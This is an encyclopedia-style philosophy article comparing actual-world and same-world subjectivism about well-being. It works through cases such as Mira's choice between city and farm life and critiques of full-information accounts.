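# Actual-World and Same-World Subjectivism about Well-Being

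## Well-being, attitudes and the question of which attitudes count

In philosophy, well-being, or welfare, is how well a life goes for the person living it. Subjectivists about well-being hold that things are good for a person because of her attitudes towards them, such as wanting, liking or valuing them. But a person's choices can change her attitudes, and someone who takes up a career or has a child may come to want quite different things. Subjectivists therefore have to say which of a person's attitudes count. Actual-world subjectivists count the attitudes she actually has, while same-world subjectivists count those she would have if the option in question came about. In an older tradition, what counts is what she would want if she were fully informed.

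### Good for someone

Well-being concerns what is good for someone, which can differ from what is good in other ways. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, the serenity of a Vermeer painting is a kind of goodness, but it is not good for the painting. Giving money to charity may be morally good, but whether it is also good for the giver is a further question. When wicked people thrive, that is good for them, but Heathwood (2014) observes in *Subjective theories of well-being* that the world might be better if they did badly.

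Many goods are instrumental, meaning that they are good for people only because of what they lead to. Heathwood's example is winning the lottery, which is good for someone because it pays for college or holidays, and those may also matter only for their effects. A basic good is good for a person in itself. According to Kelley's *Subjective Theories of Ill-Being*, its value does not come merely from its causing something else of value or from its having valuable things as parts.

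Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, supposes that he loves cats and has one. The cat is useful because it keeps pests away, but if having a cat is a basic good for him, then free pest control from another source would not make up for having no cat. Theories of well-being are about basic goods of this kind.

### Subjectivism and its rivals

A pro-attitude is any favourable attitude, such as wanting something, liking it, valuing it or having it as a goal. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) gives a rough account on which someone with a pro-attitude towards a thing tends to be motivated to bring it about, to be glad when she thinks it has happened, to think of it with pleasure or to see it in a good light. Bykvist distinguishes favouring a thing from merely preferring it to its absence. For example, he prefers not having a headache to having one, but his attitude to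 not having one is neutral. If such a preference were enough for well-being, a person could improve her life by acquiring a wish not to have headaches and then not having them, which seems wrong.

Subjectivists hold that pro-attitudes such as wanting, liking or valuing make things basically good for a person. Sobel (2009) insists in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that a person's desires ground her good and do not merely track it. Someone with sound enough instincts might only ever want things that were good for her anyway. Her wants would be a perfect guide to her good, but subjectivism could still be false of her, because those things would have been good for her even if she had not wanted them. Heathwood traces the issue back to a question in the style of Socrates, which asks whether we want friendship because it is good for us or it is good for us because we want it.

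Hedonists recognise one basic good, pleasure. Objective-list theorists recognise several, typically including knowledge and friendship, and most hold that some of these benefit a person whatever she feels about them. A subjectivist can agree that friendship is good for nearly everyone, since nearly everyone wants it or enjoys what comes of it. She disagrees with the objective-list theorist about why it is good for them, and about whether it is good for the rare person who neither wants it nor enjoys what comes of it.

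Hedonism is harder to classify. On Heathwood's account, it is an objective theory if pleasure is a plain sensation that someone might not care about. If pleasure is itself partly an attitude of liking, hedonism is a form of subjectivism. Philosophers have not settled how to distinguish subjective from objective theories in general. In *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being*, Wall and Sobel (2025) propose distinguishing subjectivism by the role it gives "warrantless" attitudes in grounding well-being, and they argue that the choice of distinction affects the force of the classic arguments.

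A long-standing objection to subjectivism is that people can want worthless things. John Rawls imagined someone whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. If this person gets to count grass all day, a subjectivist seems committed to saying that the life is going very well. Some subjectivists, Rawls among them, accept this conclusion. Heathwood suggests that it is easier to accept than it looks, because subjectivists can grant only that the life is good for the grass-counter and still deny that it is excellent or morally good.

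### The alienation constraint

Many people accept that drawback because of an idea in Peter Railton's *Facts and Values* (1986). In a passage quoted in Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, Railton says that what is intrinsically valuable for a person must connect with something that would appeal to him at least a little, if he were thinking rationally and knew what was at stake. Any account on which a person's good might leave him wholly unengaged would be, in Railton's phrase, "intolerably alienated". Philosophers now test theories of well-being against the requirement that a person's good must be able to engage him, which they call the alienation constraint.

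Heathwood illustrates the appeal of subjectivism with an imaginary man called Henry, who reads a philosophy book whose author counts knowledge among the basic goods. Henry wants a good life, so he works through an entomology textbook and learns a vast amount about insects. He does not care that he has this knowledge, he never will, and he has no practical use for it. If Henry is no better off, then it is false that knowledge is good for people regardless of their attitudes.

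Removing knowledge from the list does not solve the problem. If something is good for people whatever their attitudes, someone could in principle be indifferent to it, and the same problem would arise for that person as for Henry. Subjectivists avoid this because they hold that nothing is good for Henry unless it connects with something he favours.

This argument for subjectivism is not decisive. Heathwood allows that Railton's thought more or less restates subjectivism, so an opponent may think it begs the question, and he offers Henry's case partly for that reason. One can also accept the thought and reject subjectivism. On a demanding reading, which Fanciullo calls the resonance constraint, a thing is good for someone only if she takes a valuing attitude towards that very thing. He thinks this is too strict. Infants, cats and dogs probably cannot value anything in the required sense, yet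 health and happiness are surely good for an infant. And a woman might spend her days eating, dancing and reading with great enjoyment without ever valuing her enjoyment in that sense. The demanding reading implies that her life would go no better than one spent staring blankly at a wall.

Fanciullo proposes a weaker requirement instead. A basic good must come with some affective engagement, meaning some positive feeling connected with it, but the person need not value the good itself. His example is Ann, whose job bores her, whose family manipulates her and whose religion only shames her. Nothing connected with any of them engages her, so a theorist who insisted that they were good for her anyway would be alienating her from her own good. Hedonists and desire theorists can easily accept this requirement. Objective-list theorists can accept it if they choose their lists carefully. Kelley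 notes that some include only goods, such as friendship, that already involve positive attitudes.

If Fanciullo is right, one can accept Railton's thought without holding that things are good for a person because of her attitudes. Peter Königs is more pessimistic in *Why Be a Subjectivist about Wellbeing?* (2022), where he argues that nobody has satisfactorily stated the idea that a person's good must fit her or resonate with her, at least not in a way that would support subjectivism. This objection weakens Henry's case less than it weakens the general idea. The case is still decent evidence that nothing can be good for a person who is entirely indifferent to it, but weaker evidence that her attitudes make the thing good, since a hedonist would also say that Henry got nothing out of his insects.

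### When getting what one wants does no good

Railton requires a person's good to attract him "at least if he were rational and aware". This qualification is needed because what people actually want often does them no good. In Sobel's example, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be doomed and unsatisfying. If she marries him, she gets what she wanted but does not benefit. People can also lack a desire for something that would benefit them. Sobel supposes that he has no desire to try pineapple but would love the taste if he did. His present lack of interest does not show that eating pineapple would not benefit him.

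A defender of actual wants could reply that the wedding was of some basic good to the woman because she wanted it so much, and that years of unhappiness then far outweighed this good. That position is coherent, but a subjectivist who takes it still has to explain why the unhappy years count against the marriage. Her natural explanation is that the woman dislikes the marriage once she is in it, which relies on an attitude other than the original longing.

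One explanation of what went wrong is that the woman lacked information, and would not have wanted the marriage had she known what it would be like. The other is that she relied on the attitudes she had beforehand, when the ones that matter are those she would have as this man's wife. Both explanations lead to the same conclusion here and in the case of the pineapple, which Sobel would want if he knew the taste and would enjoy if he ate it.

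The descriptions can pick out different attitudes even when the person is well informed. Bykvist imagines a philosopher who could either take a teaching post in Oxford or move to Sweden and become a professional folk fiddler. He will come to prefer whichever life he chooses to the other. He could know this in advance, along with a great deal about both lives, and still not know which of the two preferences determines which life is better for him.

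### When, where and under what conditions

According to Kelley's general statement of subjectivism, the things that are basically good for someone must connect suitably with her positive attitudes "under the proper conditions". The statement leaves these conditions unspecified, and subjectivists disagree about when she must have the attitudes, in which world, and in what state of mind.

A person's attitudes can also change within a single life, which raises the question of whether past, present or future ones count. Heathwood describes someone who wants for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday but becomes strongly averse to it as the day approaches. Most people would give priority to his present aversion, however long he had held the old desire, which suggests that past desires don't count. Yet many also think that we should respect the wishes of the dead for their sake, which suggests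 that past desires can sometimes count. And if the man doesn't jump and then regrets it for years, perhaps it was in his interest to force himself to do it. Heathwood leaves open how to weigh these past, present and future attitudes.

A possible world is a complete way things could be, and the actual world is the way things are. In one possible world Sobel's woman marries her sweetheart, and in another she stays single. In each world she can have attitudes about either life. While single, for example, she has a view of married life. It helps to distinguish the world in which she holds an attitude from the life that the attitude is about.

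Suppose she actually stays single and goes on longing for the marriage. An actual-world subjectivist judges whether married life would be good for her by her longing, while a same-world subjectivist judges it by the dismay she would feel as a wife. A rule about when an attitude must be held could not decide between the two, because she never leads the married life and so does not feel the dismay at any time.

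The remaining question is whether the woman's attitudes count as they are or only as they would be after some improvement. According to Sobel, most of the influential subjectivists have chosen improvement, usually in the form of full information about the options. Strictly speaking, the improved woman also lives in another possible world, but the theorist picks that world because of what she knows there, and she need not be married in it. One could also ask what the married woman would want if she were better informed, so a view about information does not by itself settle which world's attitudes count.

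### The thing wanted, or wanting and getting it

Subjectivists also disagree about what exactly is good for a person when she gets what she wants. Suppose Ronnie wants to dance at a party, and he does. On the object view, as described in Van Weelden's *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value* (2018), the good for Ronnie is his dancing. His desire explains why dancing is good for him but isn't part of the good. On the combination view, which Van Weelden calls the combo view, the good is the combination of his wanting to dance and his dancing.

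Van Weelden concedes that the two views may never differ about how well off Ronnie is, but he prefers the object view because it fits subjectivism better. Dancing appeals to Ronnie, but unless he is very unusual, he is not after the more complicated state of having a desire and satisfying it. Yet on the combination view, that state is good for him whether or not he desires it. One can resist this argument by loosening the definition of subjectivism, as Heathwood does when he counts a theory as subjective if each basic good either is the object of a pro-attitude or involves one.

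The choice between the object view and the combination view matters a little more when an option would change what someone wants. Wanting and getting combine only in a world where the person has both, so anyone who starts from the combination view already leans, without argument, towards the attitudes held in the world where the thing comes about. The object view leaves the question open, because the wanting and the thing wanted can belong to different worlds. From here on, "good for her" therefore applies to the thing she favours, as it does in Bykvist and Pallies. Bykvist, who thinks that what counts is how a person feels about a life while leading it, remarks that he could easily restate his theory in the other form.

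## The two views: attitudes in the actual world or in the world of the option

Lin (2017), in *Against Welfare Subjectivism*, states subjectivism much as Kelley does, but adds that a thing is basically good for a person to the extent that she has the right kind of favourable attitude towards it under the right conditions, so the more strongly she favours it, the better it is for her. Actual-world and same-world subjectivists can both accept this formula. They disagree about which possible world she must have the attitude in for the conditions to be right.

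Lin distinguishes the two views in *Why Subjectivists about Welfare Needn't Idealize* (2019), where he argues that subjectivists don't need to appeal to idealised attitudes. He is not a subjectivist. In the 2017 paper, he argues against nearly every existing version of subjectivism by examining what it implies about newborn infants. He thinks a theory's being false of infants may be reason enough to reject it, even if its defenders meant it only for adults.

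### Two definitions

The definitions below are reconstructions. They fill in the conditions in Lin's general formula, and the wording is not his.

- Actual-world subjectivism: something that happens in a possible world is basically good for a person in that world if and only if, and to the extent that, she has the right kind of pro-attitude towards it in the actual world.
- Same-world subjectivism: something that happens in a possible world is basically good for a person in that world if and only if, and to the extent that, she has the right kind of pro-attitude towards it in that same possible world.

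The actual world is a possible world, and the two definitions coincide there. If Sobel's woman never marries her sweetheart, both views judge her single life by the attitudes she has while single. Provided that the views agree about everything else, such as which kinds of attitude count, they agree about how well off everyone actually is. They can disagree only about lives that nobody leads, such as the married life she never has.

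The disagreement matters when people make choices, because they are comparing lives of which at most one will be actual. It also matters when someone looks back and wonders whether she missed out. If the woman asks at sixty whether marrying him would have been better for her, the answer depends on how good a life she did not live would have been. Van Weelden notes, crediting a reviewer, that the object view and the combination view might likewise differ over unrealised prospects.

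The two views also agree about an unrealised life if the person would have the same attitudes in it as she actually has. Most small choices are like this. Someone who prefers tea to coffee will still prefer it whichever she orders, so it makes no difference which world's attitudes count.

### The pineapple

Suppose that Sobel never tries pineapple, although he would love it if he did. In the actual world he has no pro-attitude towards eating pineapple, so actual-world subjectivism seems to imply that eating it would be of no basic good to him. It would not be bad for him either, since he is not averse to it. In the world where he eats pineapple he loves it, so same-world subjectivism implies that eating it would be good for him to the extent that he loves it there.

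Nearly everyone will agree with the same-world subjectivist about this. But the case supports the appeal to informed desires just as well, because eating the pineapple would both acquaint him with the taste and give him the new attitude.

Sobel is indifferent to pineapple in the actual world, so one might object that same-world subjectivists lose the connection between a person and his good that made subjectivism attractive. They can reply as Sobel does to a similar worry about informed desires. A parent who tells a child to try something because she might like it is appealing to what happens to please the child. If Sobel would like butter pecan ice cream once he tried it, then it already suits him, even though he doesn't yet want any.

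Actual-world subjectivists have a better reply than denying that pineapple would benefit him. Sobel discusses a proposal by Donald Hubin, who gives authority only to a person's actual intrinsic desires, meaning his desires for things for their own sake. On this proposal, if someone is disappointed when he gets what he thought he wanted, that is a sign that he never intrinsically desired it. Sobel allows that this makes the appeal to actual desires much more palatable, and perhaps as accurate about cases as the appeal to idealised desires.

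In the pineapple case, the reply would be that Sobel already wants to eat things he enjoys, so pineapple would be a means to enjoyment, and the enjoyment would be the basic good. This is plausible for Sobel and for most people, but it makes the benefit depend on a general wish that someone could lack. A man might eat only to stay alive and have no wish to enjoy his food. If he would love pineapple, it is hard to believe that eating it would do him no basic good merely because he lacked that wish beforehand. People who do have the general wish want things that they will like when they get them. Whether pineapple satisfies Sobel's wish therefore depends on whether he would like it in the world where he eats it, and that liking is the attitude that same-world subjectivists count.

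Yu (2022) describes a similar case in *Hidden Desires*, but with a competing preference. Someone who likes Japanese food and has never eaten Burmese food wants the Japanese food more. If she tried the Burmese food, she would love it so much that she would want it far more than the Japanese food. Yu concludes that she would be much better off with the Burmese food and so has at least some self-interested reason to choose it. An actual-world subjectivist who looked only at the diner's present desires for the two cuisines would have to say that the Japanese meal was better for her. The subjectivist could again use Hubin's reply, which is plausible here too because most diners want to enjoy their dinner.

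Yu directs this example against a proposal by Dale Dorsey about reasons. As Yu explains it, Dorsey distinguishes how well off a person would be from what she has self-interested reason to do. On Dorsey's view, her reasons depend on how things rank for her as she actually is, even if another choice would leave her just as well off or better off. One could then agree with same-world subjectivists that the Burmese dinner would be better for her but deny that this gives her any reason to order it. Actual-world subjectivism is more radical, because it implies that the dinner would not be better for her, apart from her general wish to enjoy her food. People may be drawn to actual-world subjectivism partly because they think a person has to choose in light of what she now cares about, but that thought is compatible with either view of how good the options are.

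Yu thinks the intuition is perhaps strongest where someone can't satisfy a desire. Suppose a man badly wants to be taller but can do nothing about his height. If he came to want to be exactly as tall as he is, he would have a satisfied desire in place of a frustrated one, and Yu finds it plausible that he would be much better off. Same-world subjectivists can agree, because in the world where he is content with his height, he has what he wants. Actual-world subjectivists judge that world by his actual desire to be taller, and by that standard he is exactly as badly off as before, because he is no taller. They can still count other things he actually wants, such as peace of mind, but they can't count his being content with his height as a gain in itself, however much better he would feel about his life. This is a serious problem for actual-world subjectivism, although some people will suspect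 that same-world subjectivism makes it too easy to improve a life by changing what someone wants.

### Mira's choice

These cases are easier than many real ones, because a person can want to enjoy food without having an opinion about which food it will be. The two views are harder to reconcile when the person already has an opinion of the other life and leading that life would change it.

Mira lives in the city and could move to a farm. As things are, she rates city life 6 and farm life 2. If she moved, she would rate city life 3 and farm life 8. Higher numbers stand for stronger pro-attitudes, and each rating covers everything about the life that matters to her, including how she would feel while leading it. Bykvist sets out such cases in a grid in *Can Unstable Preferences Provide a Stable Standard of Well-Being?* (2010). The rows are the worlds in which the person holds the attitudes,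 and the columns are the lives the attitudes are about.

| | City life | Farm life |
|---|---|---|
| Mira's attitudes in the city | 6 | 2 |
| Mira's attitudes on the farm | 3 | 8 |

Suppose Mira in fact stays in the city. An actual-world subjectivist compares the numbers in the top row, which holds Mira's actual attitudes. Staying gets 6 and moving gets 2, so on this view staying is better for her. A same-world subjectivist compares the numbers on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, where each life is rated by the attitudes Mira would have while leading it. Staying still gets 6 but moving gets 8, so on this view moving is better for her.

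Let r(v, w) be the rating that Mira gives in world v to her life in world w, and let @ be the actual world. Actual-world subjectivists say that the value of the life in w for her is r(@, w), while same-world subjectivists say that it is r(w, w). These are the same number when w is the actual world, so both put city life at 6. They disagree only about whether farm life is worth 2 or 8 to her. Neither side uses the 3, which is the rating Mira would give city life if she were on the farm.

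Same-world subjectivism compares the rating Mira gives city life when living in the city with the rating she would give farm life when living on the farm. It doesn't defer to either Mira's own comparison of the two lives, including that of the person she would become if she moved. Suppose that on the farm she would rate farm life 5 instead of 8, and still rate city life 3. She would then be glad she had moved, so someone who deferred to the Mira on the farm would use the bottom row and tell her to go. But the diagonal entries are now 6 and 5, so a same-world subjectivist concludes that the city is better for her.

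To compare 6 with 2, as the actual-world subjectivist does, it is enough to know that Mira in the city prefers city life. But to compare 6 with 8, as the same-world subjectivist does, one has to assume that an 8 from Mira on the farm expresses a stronger attitude than a 6 from Mira in the city. The example assumes that she uses the same scale in both places. Suppose instead that farm life made her more effusive, and that her ratings there should be halved to match her city scale. The bottom row would become 1.5 and 4. She would still prefer the farm once she was there, but the diagonal would be 6 and 4, so staying in the city would be better for her on both views.

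The actual-world verdict depends on where Mira lives. If she moved, the bottom row would hold her actual attitudes, and farm life would be better for her by 8 to 3. This is an example of the instability that Bykvist thinks subjectivists must deal with. The values on the diagonal stay the same wherever she lives.

Hubin's reply is less useful here than it was with the pineapple. An actual-world subjectivist could say that Mira already wants to lead a life she would like while leading it. Perhaps she does, but her rating of 2 already reflects this wish. She may know that she would come to love the farm and still be unmoved, because she cares about her work in the city and thinks that as a contented farmer she would have given up something important. If she cared only about liking her life, she would rate farm life much higher than 2.

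For this reason, intuitions about Mira vary more than intuitions about pineapple. The same-world subjectivist can point out that Mira herself would have to live on the farm, and would live there with the attitudes behind the 8. The actual-world subjectivist can point out that someone who praised the farm to Mira by citing the 8 would be citing an attitude that she doesn't have and doesn't want. The case is useful mainly because it clearly separates the two views. Unlike the pineapple case, it doesn't show by itself that one of them is wrong.

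### The world of an attitude and the time of an attitude

The definition of same-world subjectivism specifies the world in which Mira must have the attitude, but not the time. A possible world is a whole history, and she has attitudes throughout the history in which she moves to the farm. People often add a time when they explain the view, by saying that what counts is how someone feels about a thing after experiencing it. This is natural with pineapple, because one bite is enough to know whether you like it.

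Suppose she would farm for most of her working life and then retire. She might rate the life she leads in each world as follows.

| | Before the choice | While living it | Looking back in old age |
|---|---|---|---|
| City life, rated in the city world | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Farm life, rated in the farm world | 2 | 8 | 5 |

Same-world subjectivists can differ over which of Mira's attitudes to count. Those who count her attitudes during each life compare 6 for city life with 8 for farm life and conclude that moving is better. Those who count her attitudes afterwards compare 6 with 5 and conclude that staying is better. Those who count her attitudes over her whole life, with equal weight for the three periods, get an average of 6 for city life and 5 for farm life, so they also conclude that staying is better. The original grid, which gave farm life a single score of 8, tacitly used the first version.

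Some desire theorists defend the "during" version. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, responds to the problem of changing desires by proposing that a desire counts as satisfied only if the person gets something while wanting it. *Change Your Desires to Fit the World or Change the World* calls this sort of theory "concurrentist", meaning that what is basically good for people is getting what they want while they still want it. Like the combination view, this requirement fits naturally with same-world subjectivism. But a same-world subjectivist need not require concurrence, and could, for example, give weight to Mira's judgement in old age of the years on the farm.

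The first column of the table shows that which world's attitudes count is a separate question from which time's attitudes count. The farm world and the city world have the same history up to the moment of choice, so Mira's attitudes before that moment are the same in both. A same-world subjectivist who counted only those early attitudes would rate farm life 2 and city life 6, and so would an actual-world subjectivist who used Mira's present ratings. The two views therefore differ in Mira's case because of the attitudes she would form after moving.

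Actual-world subjectivists also have to choose a time, because Mira's actual attitudes are not only her present ones. If she stays in the city, she may grow tired of it and by 2036 rate farm life 7. An actual-world subjectivist could count that rating too. The theory could even include a rule of simultaneity, which would judge the life Mira would have been leading on the farm in 2036 by what she thinks of it that year in the city. This would be odd but consistent. "Her present row" is therefore a convenient description of the actual-world reading only if Mira's attitudes in the city stay as they are.

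Idealising the attitudes doesn't remove the question about time either. Heathwood complains that philosophers bring in ideal desires to solve any problem for a desire theory, and that some hope such desires would never change. He replies that a fully informed person could coherently change what she wants for its own sake. If Mira knew everything relevant at both thirty and sixty, but wanted a different life at each age, someone who relied on her informed preferences would still have to say which of them counted.

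### The person in the other world may be ignorant

Same-world subjectivism resembles the appeal to full information only when someone learns what she needs to know about a life by living it, as she learns what pineapple tastes like by eating it. In those cases, the view can look like a practical version of the appeal, in which the person informs herself by living the life.

Suppose Mira on the farm believes her neighbours like her, when in fact they laugh at her out of earshot, and she never finds out. She rates her life 8, but would rate it 4 if she knew. A same-world subjectivist takes Mira's attitudes on the farm as they are, and so starts from the 8. The subjectivist can adjust this rating by asking what exactly Mira favours. If part of what she values is being liked by her neighbours, she is missing something she wants, and her life is worse than she thinks. But this adjustment still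 relies on what Mira values on the farm. A theorist who idealises would instead ask what Mira would value if she knew the truth, and the answer may differ in ways that have nothing to do with the neighbours.

Conversely, Mira in the city may be very well informed. She might have spent several summers farming and talked to people who made the same move, so that she can accurately predict how she would come to feel, and still rate farm life at 2. As Sobel describes full-information theories, they start with the actual agent and improve what she knows about her options. If more information would not change Mira's mind, these theories put farm life at 2, as actual-world subjectivism does. In the pineapple case, they gave the same result as same-world subjectivism. The full-information view is therefore distinct from both. It sometimes matches one and sometimes the other, depending on how the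 person's attitudes would respond to what she learned.

Someone could object that no amount of information would be enough for Mira in the city to grasp what farm life is like, and that her 2 only reflects how much she still has to learn. If this were always true, full information would be harder to come by than it seems. But same-world subjectivism would still not be a theory about information. Even if Mira's feelings on the farm were the only way to find out what life there was like, a same-world subjectivist would count them because she would have them there, whether or not they taught her anything.

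### Two meanings of "actualism"

Much of the literature presents subjectivists with a choice between the attitudes people actually have and those they would have under ideal conditions. Subjectivists who prefer the former are called actualists. An actualist in this sense refuses to idealise, but need not count only attitudes held in the actual world.

Same-world subjectivists show that this doesn't follow. If Mira stays in the city, nobody ever has the attitude behind the 8, so it isn't an actual attitude. It isn't an idealised one either, since the Mira who would have it might be as ignorant and confused as anyone else. A choice between actual and ideal attitudes therefore leaves it out. Whether to idealise attitudes is a separate question from which world's attitudes count, so there are four possible combinations.

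| | Attitudes as they are | Attitudes after improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Held in the actual world | Actual-world subjectivism: what Mira in the city wants | What Mira in the city would want if she were better informed |
| Held in the world of the option | Same-world subjectivism: what Mira on the farm would want | What Mira on the farm would want if she were better informed |

"Actualism" can refer to the left-hand column or to the top row. Van Weelden uses it for the top row when he assumes, for simplicity, an "unrestricted actualist" desire theory. By his definition, the theory is actualist because it counts the desires a person has in the actual world, and unrestricted because it counts all of them. He leaves open which desires ought to count, because the answer doesn't affect his argument. Actualism in his sense differs little from same-world subjectivism as long as he is discussing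 how well off a person actually is.

The ambiguity matters more in other discussions. In *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, Lemaire (2020) defends a subjectivism with no idealising conditions against a worry about people who have adapted their attitudes to oppression. Many subjectivists think that these attitudes have to be idealised, because otherwise such people's good would be only the little they have learned to want. Lemaire argues that it is a mistake to use ideal conditions to erase or replace these attitudes, and that subjectivists can explain without such conditions why these people's good is not limited to getting what they have adapted to wanting.

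Subjectivists who reject idealisation must still choose between the two views in the left-hand column. The views differ, for example, about a woman who has grown up without any say over her own life and has no wish for independence, but who would value it highly if she had it. Independence would be of little or no basic good to her according to her attitudes in the actual world, unless it served something else she already wanted. It would be very good for her according to the attitudes she would have in the world where she was independent. Neither view requires imagining her as better informed or more rational than she would be.

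## Idealised preference and whether full information is possible

On a full-information account, the better life for Mira is the one she would prefer if she were fully informed. The fully informed Mira would understand city life and farm life equally well, so she might seem better placed to choose between them than Mira in the city or Mira on the farm. But from the late 1980s several philosophers argued that nobody could construct a fully informed Mira, even in theory.

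### How the account works

A theorist begins with Mira as she actually is, with her own temperament, tastes and concerns. He corrects her false beliefs about her options and fills in what she doesn't know, including what it would be like to lead each life. Because people can know a fact without being affected by it, as many smokers do, he also supposes she imagines each life vividly. He then removes errors in her reasoning, such as wanting an end while overlooking an obvious means to it. Finally, he works out which life this improved Mira would prefer for its own sake, and concludes that this life is better for the actual Mira.

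The theorist cannot count all of the improved Mira's preferences towards her good. She might choose to stay in the city to nurse a sick brother, knowing that her own life would go worse. If every informed preference counted, staying would be better for her by definition, and nobody could knowingly sacrifice her own good. Sobel notes that defenders since Mill have therefore allowed that some informed desires are irrelevant to a person's good, and that it has proved difficult to say which.

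Idealising adds two rows to Mira's grid.

| | City life | Farm life |
|---|---|---|
| Mira's attitudes in the city | 6 | 2 |
| The Mira of the city, fully informed | 5 | 7 |
| Mira's attitudes on the farm | 3 | 8 |
| The Mira of the farm, fully informed | 5 | 7 |

If Mira is actually in the city, the theorist uses the second row and concludes that moving would be better for her, by 7 to 5. In the earlier notation, let i(v) be a world in which Mira starts out as she is in v and then becomes fully informed. The value for Mira of her life in w is then r(i(@), w).

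In this example, the theorist can start with either Mira, because both give the same ratings once informed. That would be a great advantage, since the answer would no longer change when she moved. But informed preferences need not agree. If the second row were 7 and 4, there would be two informed preferences, and the theorist would have to choose between them.

### From competent judges to an informed counterpart

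The tradition goes back to John Stuart Mill, who proposed finding out which of two pleasures is better by relying on competent judges, people who know both from experience. Sobel states the idea more generally. If a person fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, moral considerations aside, then that option is better for her, whatever else is true of it. Mill therefore did not need Jeremy Bentham's assumption that a person's good always consists in the sensation of pleasure. But Mill's judges are other people, and those who have tried both the city and the farm may have tastes quite unlike Mira's.

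In *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick set out an account on which a person's good is what she herself would now desire if she accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to her and fully realised them in imagination. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, treats Sidgwick as the source of full-information accounts and Mill as a precursor. Sidgwick's requirement of perfect foresight handles Sobel's case of the woman who would not want to marry her sweetheart if she foresaw the marriage. His account also covers whole lives, whereas Mill compared pleasures. But because it concerns what she would desire now, it improves her knowledge of her future while relying on her present self to respond to it.

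A forecast may not change a desire or aversion that has outlived its cause. A man bitten by a dog as a child may still dread dogs, despite knowing that nearly all are harmless. Richard Brandt proposed a remedy he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person brings the relevant information to mind repeatedly, vividly and at appropriate times. Nobody urges values on the person, and the desires he has at the end are rational. Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* that Brandt wanted "good" to mean what it is rational to desire in this sense. Brandt limited the information to the accepted science of the person's day, what public evidence supports and the principles of logic. He thus specified where the information comes from and how it affects desires, which Sidgwick's forecast leaves open.

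David Lewis, who was defending a theory of value in general, put more weight on imagination. Someone can read that farmers get up at four in winter without taking in what forty such winters would be like. For Lewis, a thing's value depends on whether we would want to want it under the fullest imaginative acquaintance with it. An addict who imagines his next dose perfectly and craves it all the more, but wishes he didn't, therefore doesn't value it in Lewis's sense.

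Three years before Lewis, Peter Railton addressed a different problem, which is that an informed person's own wants may suit only someone equally well informed. A fully informed Mira would have no use for a beginners' course in farming because she would already know everything in it, but the actual Mira might love it. Railton therefore asked what the informed counterpart would want her actual self to want or pursue. Rosati calls theories of this kind "Ideal Advisor" accounts. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, observes that even leading critics of such accounts regard Railton's change as an improvement.

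### Which representation of the facts?

Velleman objects that Brandt's procedure has no definite result. Facts affect what people want only when people represent them, for example in words, pictures or figures. People can represent the same fact accurately in many ways, and these can affect their desires differently. So until someone chooses a representation, there is no answer to what a person would want after confronting the facts, and hence none to what is good for her.

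Requiring that information be vivid doesn't settle how to present it. Mira could watch a film of lambs being born at dawn or read a shepherd's hour-by-hour diary of the same night. Both could be vivid, but one might make her want to farm and the other put her off it.

A defender of Brandt could show Mira every representation, but she would have to see them in some order and proportion, and these might also affect her preferences. Lewis's emphasis on imaginative acquaintance suggests a better answer. Someone deciding whether to lead a life has a reason to picture it as it would be for the person leading it, and a film or diary of a shepherd's life is useful only so far as it helps with that. This answers much of Velleman's objection, but the theorist now has to explain how Mira could acquire such a picture of every life open to her.

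### Trying out lives

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this is unworkable. In outline, the argument runs as follows.

1. To compare the lives open to her, the informed person has to know what each would be like for her.
2. She can learn this either from reports or by experiencing the lives herself.
3. Reports are not enough, because nobody can fully understand some experiences without having had them.
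4. If she leads the lives one after another and remembers them, her memories change what the later lives are like.
5. If she forgets each life before beginning the next, she ends up with separate judgements from different points of view, and nothing to turn them into one.
6. So no single point of view provides the comparison that the account requires.

Sobel illustrates the fourth premise with a first kiss. Someone who has kissed people in a dozen other lives can kiss somebody new, but her past experience prevents her from finding out in this way what the kiss would be like for a novice. The same is true of any life that depends on ignorance. A woman who has sampled every career can't then experience growing up in a closed religious community the way someone who had never heard of any other life would.

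Changing the order of experiences sometimes helps. The informed person could sample her first kiss before later ones. But no order works for two lives that each depend on never having known the other, such as growing up in one or other of two closed communities, because she would already know the first life when she sampled the second.

Forgetting is a more promising solution. She could lead one life, lose all memory of it, lead the next as a novice and recover all her memories at the end. This is less far-fetched than it sounds, because many adults remember their first kiss well enough to compare it with later ones. People who have lost their innocence can still know what it was like. If the memories come back intact, forgetting solves the problem raised by the first-kiss case.

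It does much less to show which attitudes should count once the memories are back. Suppose that Mira leads both lives in this way and rates city life 6 while she is in the city and farm life 8 while she is on the farm. A theorist who compares these ratings is using the diagonal of the grid, and has become a same-world subjectivist. If he instead asks Mira to compare the lives once she remembers both, her answer will depend on the attitudes she has then. She may remember loving the farm and no longer see why she did. Her memories don't determine whether she should defer to that love or dismiss it, so she still faces the problem that full information was meant to solve.

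The writer Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, replies that Sobel demands an infallible judge. If the informed person may sometimes be wrong, she can occasionally contradict herself and work with incomplete information. Gwern adds that the demand would count against every ethical theory, because anyone who follows one will sometimes make mistakes. The essay also describes a proposal by Stephen Campbell, who has the informed person compare lives in pairs, uses points to break ties, and accepts a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise.

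These are good replies for someone who uses informed preferences as evidence of what is good for people, but they are harder for a full-information theorist to use. She holds that the informed preference makes a life better, so there is no prior fact about which life is better that the judge could get nearly right. Campbell can speak of accuracy because he ranks lives by how satisfying they feel and assumes there is already a fact about that.

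Anton Tupa, whose dissertation Gwern also discusses, rejects the third premise. He argues that a judge could assess a life flawlessly from factual knowledge, without taking the point of view of the person living it, and he doubts that knowing what something is like matters much for evaluating it. Some decision theorists defend a related claim about ordinary choices. They argue that a person can't know beforehand what her first kiss will be like, but she can estimate how much she will value it from what other people tell her and how they behave.

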